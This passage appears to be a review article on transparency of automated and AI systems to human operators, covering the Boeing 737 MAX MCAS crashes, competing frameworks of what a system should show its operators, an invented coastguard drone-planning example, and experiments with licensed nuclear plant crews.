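# Transparency, understandability and predictability of intelligent systems for human teammates

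## What transparency means for someone working with an intelligent system

Pilots, drivers, plant operators and others who share their work with an automated system need to know what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, call a system transparent to the extent that the people working with it can know these things. Much of the field's early work took place in aircraft cockpits, and its clearest recent case is the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

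### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigators, these engines tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack. This is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if it is too high. MCAS countered the pitch-up tendency by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a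 large surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots call such adjustments trimming. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold.

MCAS took its angle of attack reading from a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. On both flights the left-hand sensor read far too high, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 on the Ethiopian one. The pilots could stop MCAS by trimming the nose back up with their thumb switches, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later.

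The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that neither the crew manuals nor the training mentioned it. No display showed when it was acting. Boeing had intended every MAX to show a message, AOA DISAGREE, when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Only about a fifth of airlines had selected that indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing noticed the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

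The Ethiopian crew had more information available than the Lion Air crew. In an emergency directive nine days after the first crash, the US aviation regulator described the repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to cut off the electric trim motor. In *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, testimony to the US House of Representatives on behalf of the field's professional society, Endsley (2019) said the pilots in both accidents had no previous knowledge of MCAS, which is accurate for the Lion Air crew but too broad for the Ethiopian crew.

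*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2023), a NASA-led study, places the start of the pilots' confusion before MCAS did anything, although most discussion of the crashes centres on MCAS. As the Lion Air aircraft raised its nose for take-off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall, which is usually fatal a few feet above the ground. Seconds later, messages appeared showing that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The 737 feeds the two pilots' displays from separate sensors and computers, and the crew must work out which side has failed. The captain called for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not respond, and later had trouble finding the checklist. The crew then retracted the flaps, a routine step after take-off, and unknowingly armed MCAS.

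An indicator showing MCAS at work would therefore have come too late for the crew's first confusion, which began with the sensor.

When MCAS acted, the controls no longer behaved as a 737 pilot would expect. On earlier models, pulling the column back stops any electric trim that is pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this cutout for MCAS because MCAS was supposed to trim the nose down while a pilot was pulling. Pulling would therefore stop nose-down trim from the autopilot but not from MCAS, and the pilot could not see which of them was trimming. The designer could predict the system completely, but the pilot could not predict whether pulling would help, which Barshi and colleagues call apparent non-determinism. In a follow-up, *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024) found a related fault that no display would have removed. Pushing the column always stopped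 nose-up trim, whatever its source, so the two directions followed different rules. They also note that the original design set no limit on how often MCAS could act, so uncorrected movements could add up until the pilots were no longer strong enough to counter them.

The Lion Air captain trimmed the nose back up after each of 21 MCAS activations without telling the first officer. He then handed over control. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived.

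People who study cockpits already knew about these problems. When automated flight controls first entered airline service, Earl Wiener found that pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into that situation, and what it would do next. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand their automation. She adds that confusion is most likely when the automation acts without a command immediately beforehand, the pilot has gaps in knowledge about it, and the feedback is weak. All three conditions were present on the Lion Air flight.

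*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (Jamieson et al., 2022) calls the crashes "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency" and draws lessons from them for nuclear power. The description fits the Lion Air flight better than the Ethiopian one, whose crew did find the right switches. It does not fully explain either crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash.

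### Could the crews have responded better?

There is evidence that pilots could control the aircraft despite the fault. The night before the crash, another crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft to Jakarta with the same false sensor reading. According to KNKT, that captain compared his display with the first officer's and with the standby instruments, concluded that his own was wrong, and gave the first officer control. When the stabiliser kept moving by itself, he treated it as a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots memorise a procedure, and cut off the electric trim. The stick shaker ran for about 96 minutes, and they landed safely. The investigators also criticised the crew that crashed. The first officer's training records showed earlier difficulty with handling the aircraft and finding the right checklist, and the captain did not warn him about the trim when handing over control.

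Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise unintended trim, act immediately and follow the memorised procedure. The NTSB found that the simulator tests behind the assessment reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the faulty sensor, so the test pilots faced no stick shaker or conflicting messages. On all three real flights, the pilots responded differently from what Boeing had assumed.

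Endsley answers criticism of the pilots with evidence of how crews generally behave. When researchers recreated one earlier automation accident, 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the pilots who had crashed. A NASA study found that pilots had an 86% chance of responding correctly to "textbook" emergencies and a 7% chance for emergencies they had not trained for. She argues that blaming individual pilots leaves the same design in place for the next pilot.

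The crew that coped also had help from an off-duty first officer in the cockpit, who noticed that the aircraft was diving, and the captain had discussed the newly replaced sensor with an engineer before departure. Even so, they recovered without finding out what was wrong. In his report, the captain blamed the speed trim system, which MCAS was part of, and suspected that a difference in airspeed readings had triggered it. He did not tell the engineer in Jakarta about the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The engineers there worked on the airspeed and altitude faults and released the aircraft with the bad sensor still in place. KNKT concluded that an AOA DISAGREE message would probably have led them to the sensor.

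The Ethiopian crew followed the directive and cut off the electric trim. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to hold the column back by force, and the aircraft's rising speed made trimming by hand harder. About half a minute before impact, they apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS activated again. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* (2023), Ethiopia's final report gave the repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause, and the NTSB contested the report within two days.

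A different crew might well have saved the Lion Air flight, since another crew had landed with the same fault the night before. But only one of the three crews that met this fault landed, so knowing this is of little help in deciding what to fix.

### The definition, and other uses of the word

Endsley, Bolte and Jones defined transparency in 2003 as "the understandability and predictability of the system". *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), a chapter in the US National Academies' study of human-AI teams, applies this definition to AI.

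Understandability is how well a person can grasp what the system is doing, why, and within what limits. Predictability is how well they can foresee the system's next actions, their results, and its failures. One usually helps the other, but a person can have some of one without the other. The Lion Air captain kept countering the nose-down trim, which suggests he had come to expect it, but nothing on the cockpit recording suggests he knew what was causing it.

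How understandable and predictable a system is depends on the person. MCAS was predictable to an engineer who had the design documents. Transparency in this sense means that the operator can understand and predict the system with the knowledge, displays and time they actually have. The operator is anyone who works with the system, supervises it or can overrule it.

Other fields use "transparency" differently, and the National Academies list several of these uses. Organisational transparency concerns how openly a company or agency accounts for what it does. Data transparency concerns the data that go into a system, and algorithmic transparency concerns whether people can inspect its logic. In the case of the MAX, an international review found that Boeing had failed to inform the US regulator of significant design changes, which was a failure of organisational transparency. These senses are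 separate from transparency to the pilot. Publishing every line of the MCAS code would not have helped a pilot with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeeds in the minutes available. A pilot can know that MCAS is trimming the nose down, and that the thumb switches will stop it, without reading the code.

### What the operator has to work with

A system's transparency to someone shows first in that person's situation awareness. Endsley's definition, which the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) also uses, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. The Lion Air pilots perceived a good deal. They felt the stick shaker, read the messages, and had trim wheels beside them that turned whenever the stabiliser moved. But they did not understand that one bad sensor was causing both the alerts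 and the trim movements, so they could not project that retracting the flaps would bring on nose-down trim, or that the trim would return five seconds after each correction. A review by Endsley found 47 studies, in aviation, military operations and other areas, in which situation awareness predicted performance.

Situation awareness changes from moment to moment, while a mental model is a person's lasting picture of how a system works, which they use to interpret and predict what it does. A pilot who came to the MAX from an earlier 737 would have expected a pull on the column to stop the trim. The same pilot would have expected an AOA DISAGREE message if the sensors differed, and KNKT notes that crews had no way of knowing that their aircraft lacked this message. The pilot could reasonably have taken the absence of a message as a sign that the sensors were fine. An outdated mental model can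 do more harm than an obvious gap in knowledge, because the person has no reason to doubt it.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand, which may differ greatly from its usual reliability. The captain on the earlier Lion Air flight calibrated his trust when he checked three sets of instruments and stopped relying on his own. Researchers call accepting a system's output when it is wrong "misuse" and rejecting it when it is right "disuse". Endsley thinks the Ethiopian crew probably over-relied on the automatic throttle, which would be misuse. The throttle was set to hold 238 knots, but the aircraft accelerated to about 340. An example of disuse would be a pilot ignoring a genuine ground-proximity alarm after too many false ones. More information does not by itself ensure calibrated trust, since the operator still has to judge whether to believe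 it.

All of this adds to workload, the mental effort that a task demands of a person. Workload was very high on the Lion Air flight. The captain was dealing with the noise of the stick shaker and the repeated trimming. The first officer was searching for and then reading a checklist while talking to air traffic control, which gave the flight eight changes of heading after the crew had reported a flight control problem. KNKT saw the usual signs of overload in the captain's short replies and dropped tasks. The alerts added to the load. Each correctly indicated a disagreement somewhere in the aircraft, but together they drew attention away from the stabiliser. Extra information intended to make a system transparent can have the same effect.

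A human-AI team consists of people and an AI system doing interdependent work towards a shared goal. MCAS was a fixed control rule and hardly a teammate, but it and the pilots were adjusting the same stabiliser, and neither could do its part properly without taking account of the other. The National Academies expect AI systems to take on more of a teammate's role, in which tasks pass back and forth and each side needs current information about the other's goals, progress and condition. Human teammates need this information from each other too. The Lion Air captain and first officer also lacked a shared picture of the situation, and the handover went wrong because one of them was doing something the other did not know about.

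### Why training cannot do the whole job

A natural response to the MAX is that Boeing should have told the pilots about MCAS and trained them on it. Endsley recommends this, including simulator practice with MCAS failures. If a system always works the same way, good training can give users much of their mental model in advance.

Operators' training can go out of date because a system that learns may change what it does and can do after the course ends. In slides for a talk, *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) noted that learning systems may change every month, week or even day, and concluded: "Can't just train once and be done". The National Academies add that people may use an AI system in situations for which its developers never trained it, where its past behaviour is a poor guide. They expect operators' mental models to fall behind, so they want the system to give people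 the information they lack as they work with it. This is the committee's judgement about where the technology is heading, not the result of an experiment comparing training with better displays.

The 737 shows how the problem arises even without machine learning. Boeing kept the MAX as close as it could to the previous model, partly to reduce the need for new training, but the small difference in the trim system still made an experienced pilot's expectations wrong. After the crashes, Boeing announced that it would change the behaviour again, so that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, act only once in response to a false reading, and never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counter with the column. A pilot who had learned the original MCAS would have had to unlearn part of it. Regulators oversee such changes to an aircraft, and they happen only once in several years, so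 pilots have more time to adjust than operators of software that changes every week.

The system can supply information in two basic forms, display transparency and explanations. Display transparency is information about the system's present and upcoming operations, shown while it works, and it supports the operator's situation awareness at that moment. An explanation gives the reasons behind a decision or action, usually afterwards, and mostly improves the mental model the operator will use next time.

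## The kinds of information a transparent system gives

Live displays and explanations can carry many kinds of information, and a designer has to choose among them. Researchers have drawn up several lists of the information an operator needs. The lists overlap considerably, although they sometimes name the same thing differently or use one term for several things.

In an invented example, a coastguard operator supervises two uncrewed aircraft, Kite and Heron. One night, someone reports a small boat adrift outside the harbour, and planning software recommends sending Heron. Kite is 4 minutes from the boat and Heron is 9, but Kite has only a daylight camera. Heron has a thermal camera, which picks up body heat in the dark. The operator can accept the recommendation or send Kite.

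If the screen shows only *Recommended: Heron*, an operator who knows that Kite is closer cannot tell whether the planner has accounted for the cameras or lost track of Kite's position.

### Purpose, process and performance

An influential early list comes from research on trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), argue that trust guides people's use of automation when it is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for them to understand it completely. They identify three things on which a person can base that trust. Purpose is what the designers built the system for, and whether people are using it that way. Process is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the task. Performance is what the system does and how reliably, both now and in the past. The coastguard's screen could show:

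- Purpose: *Chooses aircraft for searches at sea. Not for use over land.*
- Process: *Ranks aircraft by arrival time, camera and battery.*
- Performance: *The recommended aircraft completed 46 of the last 50 night searches.*

These lines would hardly change from night to night. They help the operator decide how much to trust the planner in general, but they are little help in deciding whether to send Heron tonight.

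Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, interpret the same three headings more narrowly. Their example of purpose is an unmanned vehicle's current job, such as looking for threats along a route. On that reading, the purpose line would be *Find the boat reported at 22:40*. Their example of performance is that the vehicle tends to be unreliable in certain terrain. They add that Lee later proposed showing all three, with their history, in simple combined graphics to avoid overwhelming the operator.

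### Lyons's six models

By 2013, several studies had tested "transparency", but some used the word for an explanation of a robot's unexpected behaviour, and others for its reliability or its tendency to make errors in a given setting. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, thought each of these definitions useful but too narrow. He proposed six "models", or areas of knowledge, that a robotic system should share with the people using it. Four cover the robot and its surroundings, and two cover the human and the team.

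- Intention: why people built the robot and how it generally behaves towards them. *Recommends aircraft. May recall an aircraft without approval if its battery runs low.*
- Task: its current goal, its progress, its errors, and what it can do in the present conditions. *Heron: searching. 2 of 5 areas done.*
- Analysis: how it reaches decisions, and from what data. *Aircraft positions come from harbour radar.*
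- Environment: terrain, weather, dangers and time limits. *Dark. Wind 20 km/h. Tide turns in 50 minutes.*
- Teamwork: who does what, and how much the system may do on its own. *You choose the aircraft. The planner sets the route.*
- Human state: the operator's workload, stress and fatigue. *Four alerts waiting. Let the planner handle routine flights?*

Lyons explains the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The operator needs to know the robot's current goal to interpret this behavior. Hovering makes sense if the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault if the robot is supposed to be returning to base.

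His example for the analysis model is a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who knows this and hears that someone has tampered with the sensors can take over the navigation. The coastguard operator could use the radar line in the same way. If engineers had shut down the harbour radar that evening, the operator would have a reason to doubt the planner's arrival times, and the planner might not have that information.

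Lyons thinks training can teach people the robot's purpose and how it makes decisions, so the display need not show everything. He warns that experiments on people who have only just met a robot may mislead, because those people have not had such training. In the coastguard's case, a course could cover the lines about recalling aircraft and using radar, as long as nobody changes the software. The lines about Heron's progress and the wind have to be on the display.

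However, none of the six models in his list covers the predicted result of an action, such as when Heron will arrive or whether it will find the boat.

### Chen's three levels

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, give predicted results a separate level in their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. The model combines Lee's three headings with Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. It also borrows from a framework that describes a software agent by its beliefs about the world, the goals it could pursue, and the goals it has committed to.

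Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it has taken into account and the features of the situation that help it. Level 3 covers projected outcomes, the likelihood of success, and the uncertainty in those projections. For the drifting boat, the full display could read:

- Level 1, state and plan: *Recommended: send Heron to search for the boat. Heron is ready, with battery for 55 minutes.*
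- Level 2, reasons: *Kite would arrive 5 minutes sooner, but its camera cannot find a boat in the dark. Heron has a thermal camera.*
- Level 3, outcomes: *Heron arrives in 9 minutes, searches for 20, and lands with 17 minutes of battery left. Chance of finding the boat: 80%. The weather report is 3 hours old. If the wind has risen, Heron may take 13 minutes to arrive.*

Much of this could appear as graphics instead. Chen and colleagues describe a map by Kilgore and Voshell on which the vehicle that can arrive soonest has the largest icon and the best-equipped vehicle has the most solid one. Kite's icon would be large but faint and Heron's smaller but solid, so the operator could see why the planner had not chosen the nearer aircraft. A strip of blocks could show the battery level, with a red line at the reserve. The flight path could be a dashed line that turns solid once the operator approves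 it, with wider margins where the planner's confidence in the route is lower. A red mark could show that the weather report is old.

The levels of this model look like Endsley's, but they relate to each other differently. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, and each depends on the one before. To work out for themselves that Heron will reach the boat in time, operators must first notice where Heron is and how fast it flies, then understand what those facts mean together. Chen's levels describe information on a screen. The planner has already calculated the arrival time, so operators can read it without following the calculation, and a designer can show the outcome without the reasons. A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), calls the three levels independent.

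Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. The coastguard's screen could then show only two lines: *Send Heron: 9 minutes, 80% chance of finding the boat. Kite: 4 minutes, 10%.* The planner has already calculated these figures, which saves the operator some of the extra effort that a fuller display would require.

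But the operator loses a way of catching mistakes. Suppose a technician fitted Kite with a thermal camera that afternoon and nobody updated the planner's records. Anyone who knew about the new camera would spot the error in the line about Kite's camera. The short version shows only that Kite has a poor chance, so the operator would have to guess why.

There is also little evidence that a display works well when it gives actions and outcomes without reasons. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five experiments that varied the amount of information on the screen. In all five, the designers added reasons before anything else, so none tested this kind of display. Operators could instead choose how much to see, but Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that this made them no more accurate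 than a fixed setting did.

### Endsley's list and the National Academies' synthesis

Endsley's list, as the National Academies tabulate it, includes the system's key states and any change of mode. A mode is a setting that changes how the system behaves. If someone on the previous shift had left the planner in a battery-saving mode, *Recommended: Heron* might mean only that Heron had more charge. A line reading *Mode: best chance of detection* would rule that out.

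The list also separates general reliability from what engineers would call robustness, the ability to handle current and upcoming situations. A record of 46 completed searches out of 50 describes reliability, but it would be a poor guide in an approaching storm if all 50 had taken place in calm weather. The screen would then need a line such as *No past searches in winds above 40 km/h*. Calibrated trust depends on this second kind of information because the operator can use it to judge whether tonight's conditions resemble those of past searches.

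The National Academies' committee compiled its table from seven bodies of work, including the four already described. It sorted the items by Endsley's levels of awareness, with system status under perceiving, understandability under understanding, and predictability under projecting. Past performance and general reliability went into a separate group, as did information about the team. The table below compares the five schemes. A dash means the scheme has no separate entry for that information.

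| Information | Lee and See | Lyons | Chen and colleagues | Endsley | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people built the system for | Purpose | Intention | – | – | System status |
| Current state, goal and progress | Performance | Task | Level 1 | Key states and mode changes | System status |
| Data and surroundings it takes into account | – | Analysis, environment | Level 2, as constraints | Factors taken into account | System status |
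| Reasons or method | Process | Analysis | Level 2 | Reasons for actions | Understandability |
| Capabilities and limits | Process, performance | Task | Levels 2 and 3 | Ability to handle present and coming situations | Understandability, predictability |
| Predicted results | – | – | Level 3 | Future actions | Predictability |
| Past performance or reliability | Performance | Task | Levels 2 and 3 | General reliability | Separate group |
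| Uncertainty | – | – | Level 3 | Every level | Understandability, predictability |
| Human teammates' roles or state | – | Teamwork, human state | Added in 2018 | Teammates' goals and tasks | Separate group |

All five accounts include the system's current operation, its reasons or method, and some account of what it can do. They differ most in how they treat information about the future and about the human. Lee and See treat predictability as part of performance, while Chen, Endsley and the committee list predictions separately. Lyons proposed early on that the system show what it had registered about the operator, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues later extended their model to cover information passing both ways between human and system.

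The same fact can also fall under different categories across schemes, and sometimes within one. Chen and colleagues put past performance under both reasons and outcomes. In their design for controlling several unmanned vehicles, fuel belongs to level 1 when it describes a vehicle's condition and to level 2 when it explains why the planner chose that vehicle. Heron's 55 minutes of battery could go in either level. The choice matters to a researcher who wants to remove one level from the screen and measure the effect, but hardly to the operator, who needs the number wherever it appears.

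For nuclear control rooms, Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) lists five kinds of information a transparent system gives about its automation: responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects.

Designers can use the National Academies' table to check for omissions, but it is a poor guide to what a screen should show because it lists researchers' recommendations without ranking them by how much they help. An operator searching for a boat could not read everything listed above. The National Academies say more research is needed on which information is most valuable in real time.

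### Seeing into the system and seeing through it

All these lists are based on the idea that the operator should see how the system works. People who design remote-controlled machines, computer networks and mobile communications use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, for technology so well designed that users do not notice it and feel they are working directly on the task. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi and Greg Jamieson, who study automation design, call this seeing through the automation and the human-factors sense seeing into it. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart find a similar ambiguity in calls for transparent AI.

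The coastguard could want both. If the operator takes over Heron's camera by hand, software steadies the picture against the wind, and a good design lets the operator simply look around. A running list of its corrections would let the operator see into the software but would get in the way. But the operator does need to see into the planner, at least a little, to decide whether to accept what it recommends.

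Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, apply the distinction between seeing through automation and seeing into it to the 737 MAX. Boeing designed MCAS to work without pilots noticing it (seeing through), but when the sensor failed, the pilots needed to see what it was doing (seeing into).

Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that automation should always be visible. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a loss of grip without alerting the driver, and they credit it with saving thousands of lives a year. They also wonder whether a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had relied on several sensors that agreed, with better maintenance and a less confusing cockpit. They say no guidance yet exists for choosing between visible and hidden automation.

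A reasonable first question is what the person must do if the automation fails. Seeing through the system may be enough if another safeguard can deal with the failure. If the person has to recognise the failure and step in, they need to see into the system before it happens. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to counter unintended trim, so pilots needed to see into MCAS from the start.

Skraaning and colleagues also describe a compromise for systems too complex to show in full. This "translucent box" gives the operator a simplified account that is useful but limited. If the coastguard's planner were a large neural network, *Heron's camera suits the dark* might be such an account, although the network's calculation would involve far more. They found no existing method for designing such displays. They also suggest calling the seeing-into sense of transparency "apparency", to stop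 people confusing the two senses, but most researchers still say "transparency".

### Different information under the same name

If "transparency" can mean giving any of the kinds of information in the table, two experiments on it may have tested different things. In all five experiments in Bhaskara's review, the least transparent display gave basic information or a bare plan, and the next one added reasons. The third display varied: one team added uncertainty about the recommendation, three added predicted outcomes, and one added only when the system had received its information. Two of the teams that added predicted outcomes put uncertainty into a fourth display.

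On the coastguard's screen, those three versions of "high transparency" would be:

- *It is uncertain how the wind will affect Heron's speed.*
- *Heron lands with 17 minutes of battery left.*
- *Report received 1 hour ago.*

An operator could use each of these kinds of information for a different purpose. The time of the report might be worse than nothing if the operator could not tell whether an hour-old report was still accurate. The researchers who added it said that it implied nothing about the system's confidence, but it seemed to create ambiguity for operators. If operators did better with the battery line than with the time of the report, that would not show that high transparency works only some of the time.

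The format also varied. Some researchers wrote the reasons out in sentences, while others used icons, bar graphs or a wheel of coloured wedges. A poor result could therefore come from the information itself or from the way it was presented.

Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies even among displays built on the same model, Chen's levels, including among those from the laboratory that created it. One example is the robot mule in the 2018 paper, which carries supplies for a simulated infantry squad. Its level 1 display already included the strongest current influence on its reasoning, and level 2 added the main motive behind its actions. People in the "state and plan only" condition therefore already had part of a reason, which could make the benefit of adding reasons look smaller than it is.

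In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) tried to combine the evidence on transparency statistically and asked whether such a review was comparing "apples to bananas". The search found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured how well people did the task. Rajabiyazdi sorted them by how many types of information each had added to the screen: one, two, or more than two. One analysis, covering ten studies, could not establish that transparency improves performance on average (Rajabiyazdi, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*).

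Sorting experiments by how many types of information they add makes the comparisons fairer, since those that add one type are no longer grouped with those that add five. But an experiment that adds reasons is still grouped with one that adds a reliability figure. Their average effect could be close to zero because neither type helps, or because one helps and the other distracts.

The objection therefore weakens any broad claim about whether transparency works, including the claim that it does not. It applies much less to a single experiment that compares a screen with and without one known item of information. Rajabiyazdi recommends that researchers adopt a shared model of what transparency consists of and common standards for reporting results, so that evidence from different studies can be combined.

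## Showing the system's operations in real time

A live display has to get information from the software to the operator while the information is still useful. The software records some of its states, designers make those states visible, and the operator interprets the result. A display can fail at any of these steps even when the others work.

### From the software to the operator

Designers first decide which of a system's states to display. Even a simple controller for a water tank has several: the target level, the measured level, the command being sent to the inlet valve, and the current mode. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control panel displayed the wrong state. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours, while an unlit lamp led the operators to think the valve was shut. The lamp showed only whether the valve was receiving the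 signal to open, and nothing on the panel showed directly whether it had closed.

Choosing what to show is harder for a neural network, whose internal states are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, suggest showing the stages of its work instead. In their example, software that steers a ship clear of other traffic could draw boxes around the objects it has detected, label them, mark those that pose a risk of collision, and highlight the preferred course.

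The next step is to display the system's states visually. An operator can easily miss a change of mode if the display hardly changes. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite navigation signal, and the receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. A few small letters on the screen marked the change, but the electronic chart looked the same as always. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours without noticing the problem, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket.

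If every such label were large and bright, the screen would be cluttered and the one that matters would no longer stand out. Designers therefore have to decide which changes should interrupt the operator and which can wait until the operator looks for them.

Finally, operators have to take the information in, and while they study a panel about the automation, they are not watching the plant or the road. But van de Merwe and colleagues point out that a display can also save effort by showing what operators would otherwise have to remember or work out. The number of items on a screen is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will raise or lower workload.

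### Designing the picture

An integrated graphic can save the operator effort by combining several values to show how they relate. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues designed a radar screen for people supervising self-steering ships. In one of their examples, the ship is meeting another head-on, and the software plans to give way by turning 12 degrees to starboard. The display draws the planned track on the radar picture for the next three steps of six minutes each, so the navigator doesn't have to imagine the new course among the surrounding ships, as they would with text alone. A table at the side gives the exact figures.

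Ecological interface design starts from the physical laws and limits of the work and makes them visible. In a standard example, the display for a water tank shows the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining the ends of the two bars. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the water level should stay constant. When inflow exceeds outflow, the line leans and the level should rise.

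Suppose the tank springs a leak. The automatic controller opens the inlet wider and keeps the level on target, so a screen showing only the level and the target looks normal. On the ecological display, the line leans but the level does not rise. The operator can see that water is escaping, even if the designers never anticipated that leak. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists automation that hides failing components in this way as a distinct type of automation failure.

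In Endsley's approach, the designer first observes and interviews experienced operators to learn their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and what they must perceive, understand and foresee to make each decision. The display then groups this information by goal, regardless of which sensor or subsystem it comes from.

Endsley applied this thinking to a Tesla Model S in a study published in 2017. She drove the car for six months and recorded what she was aware of and any problems she had with its automation. She reported confusion about which mode the car was in, modes that affected each other unexpectedly, and awareness that varied more from moment to moment. She then drew up guidelines for driver displays and used them to recommend improvements. One specialist's diary can reveal needs that the display does not meet, but not how often other drivers would have the same trouble.

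Lane keeping shows how the method works. To decide whether to take the wheel, the driver needs to perceive whether the car is steering itself, understand whether it can still detect the lane markings, and foresee whether roadworks ahead will interrupt them. A display organised by subsystem might put the steering mode in one corner and the state of the camera in a menu. A display organised by goal would show all this information together, so the driver could check it at a glance.

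### Results across experiments

The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues covered 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, published up to January 2021. Nine measured situation awareness. Some found that it improved with more transparency, and the rest found no effect. Only two of the 17 found higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, which suggests they were processing more information. In the other, people supervising a robot rated their workload higher, mainly on the scale for physical demand. The researchers thought the extra text had given them more to read.

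These results are encouraging, but many of the experiments were very different from real operations. Twelve used students or other people with no expertise in the job, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. Skraaning and colleagues were less impressed by the tests of displays based on Chen's three levels, which make up about half of the review. They found mostly weak effects on workload and small or no effects on awareness.

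Experiments with professionals are more informative about real control rooms and ship bridges, because professionals already have ways of keeping track of their work that a new display can help or disrupt.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments in which licensed crews ran a simulated nuclear plant. The first two concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe the devices involved:

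- Interlocks block certain actions when safety is at stake.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within its normal operating values.
- Protections keep it within its safety limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

Automatic controllers and programs can change the state of the plant without any action by an operator. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component involved, provided separate screens for following controllers and programs in detail, and added messages about what the automation was doing.

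In these two experiments, crews with the transparent displays responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the plant and achieved more of their goals. They also rated the work as less complex. Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the messages also gave the cause of an equipment failure. The messages in the first experiment reported only which equipment had failed.

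Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe what appear to be the same two experiments. In the first, they found no clear effect on how well the crew and the automation performed together, and concluded that the display needed specific changes. In the second, they found a clear effect. The later paper counts both experiments as support for transparency. If they are the same experiments, the first is weaker support than the second, and how well the display was designed mattered as much as whether it showed the automation at all.

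In the third experiment, the automation took the whole plant through a cold start-up by following the operating procedures. The crew monitored it and stepped in when it could not continue. The transparent display added two screens showing the current part of the sequence, the actions already taken and still to come, and any alerts. Without it, the crew had to work out what the automation was doing from the plant's readings.

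The extra screens did not measurably improve awareness, workload, achievement of goals or self-rated performance. Crews who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its systems less often. They may have checked less because they had already found the information they needed on the screens, but missing more deviations is a real loss. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention.

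The paper advises caution in extending transparency from component-level automation to software agents. This is reasonable, but the third experiment does not show that agents were the problem. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe a 2009 experiment that is probably the same one. Its operators had never worked with automation that took control of a whole plant, and the researchers were also varying staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty. The slides report that the operators did not show the expected loss of performance from being left out of the control loop. If they were keeping up with the plant anyway, the additional screens could do little to help them and could still distract them.

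### Navigators supervising a self-steering ship

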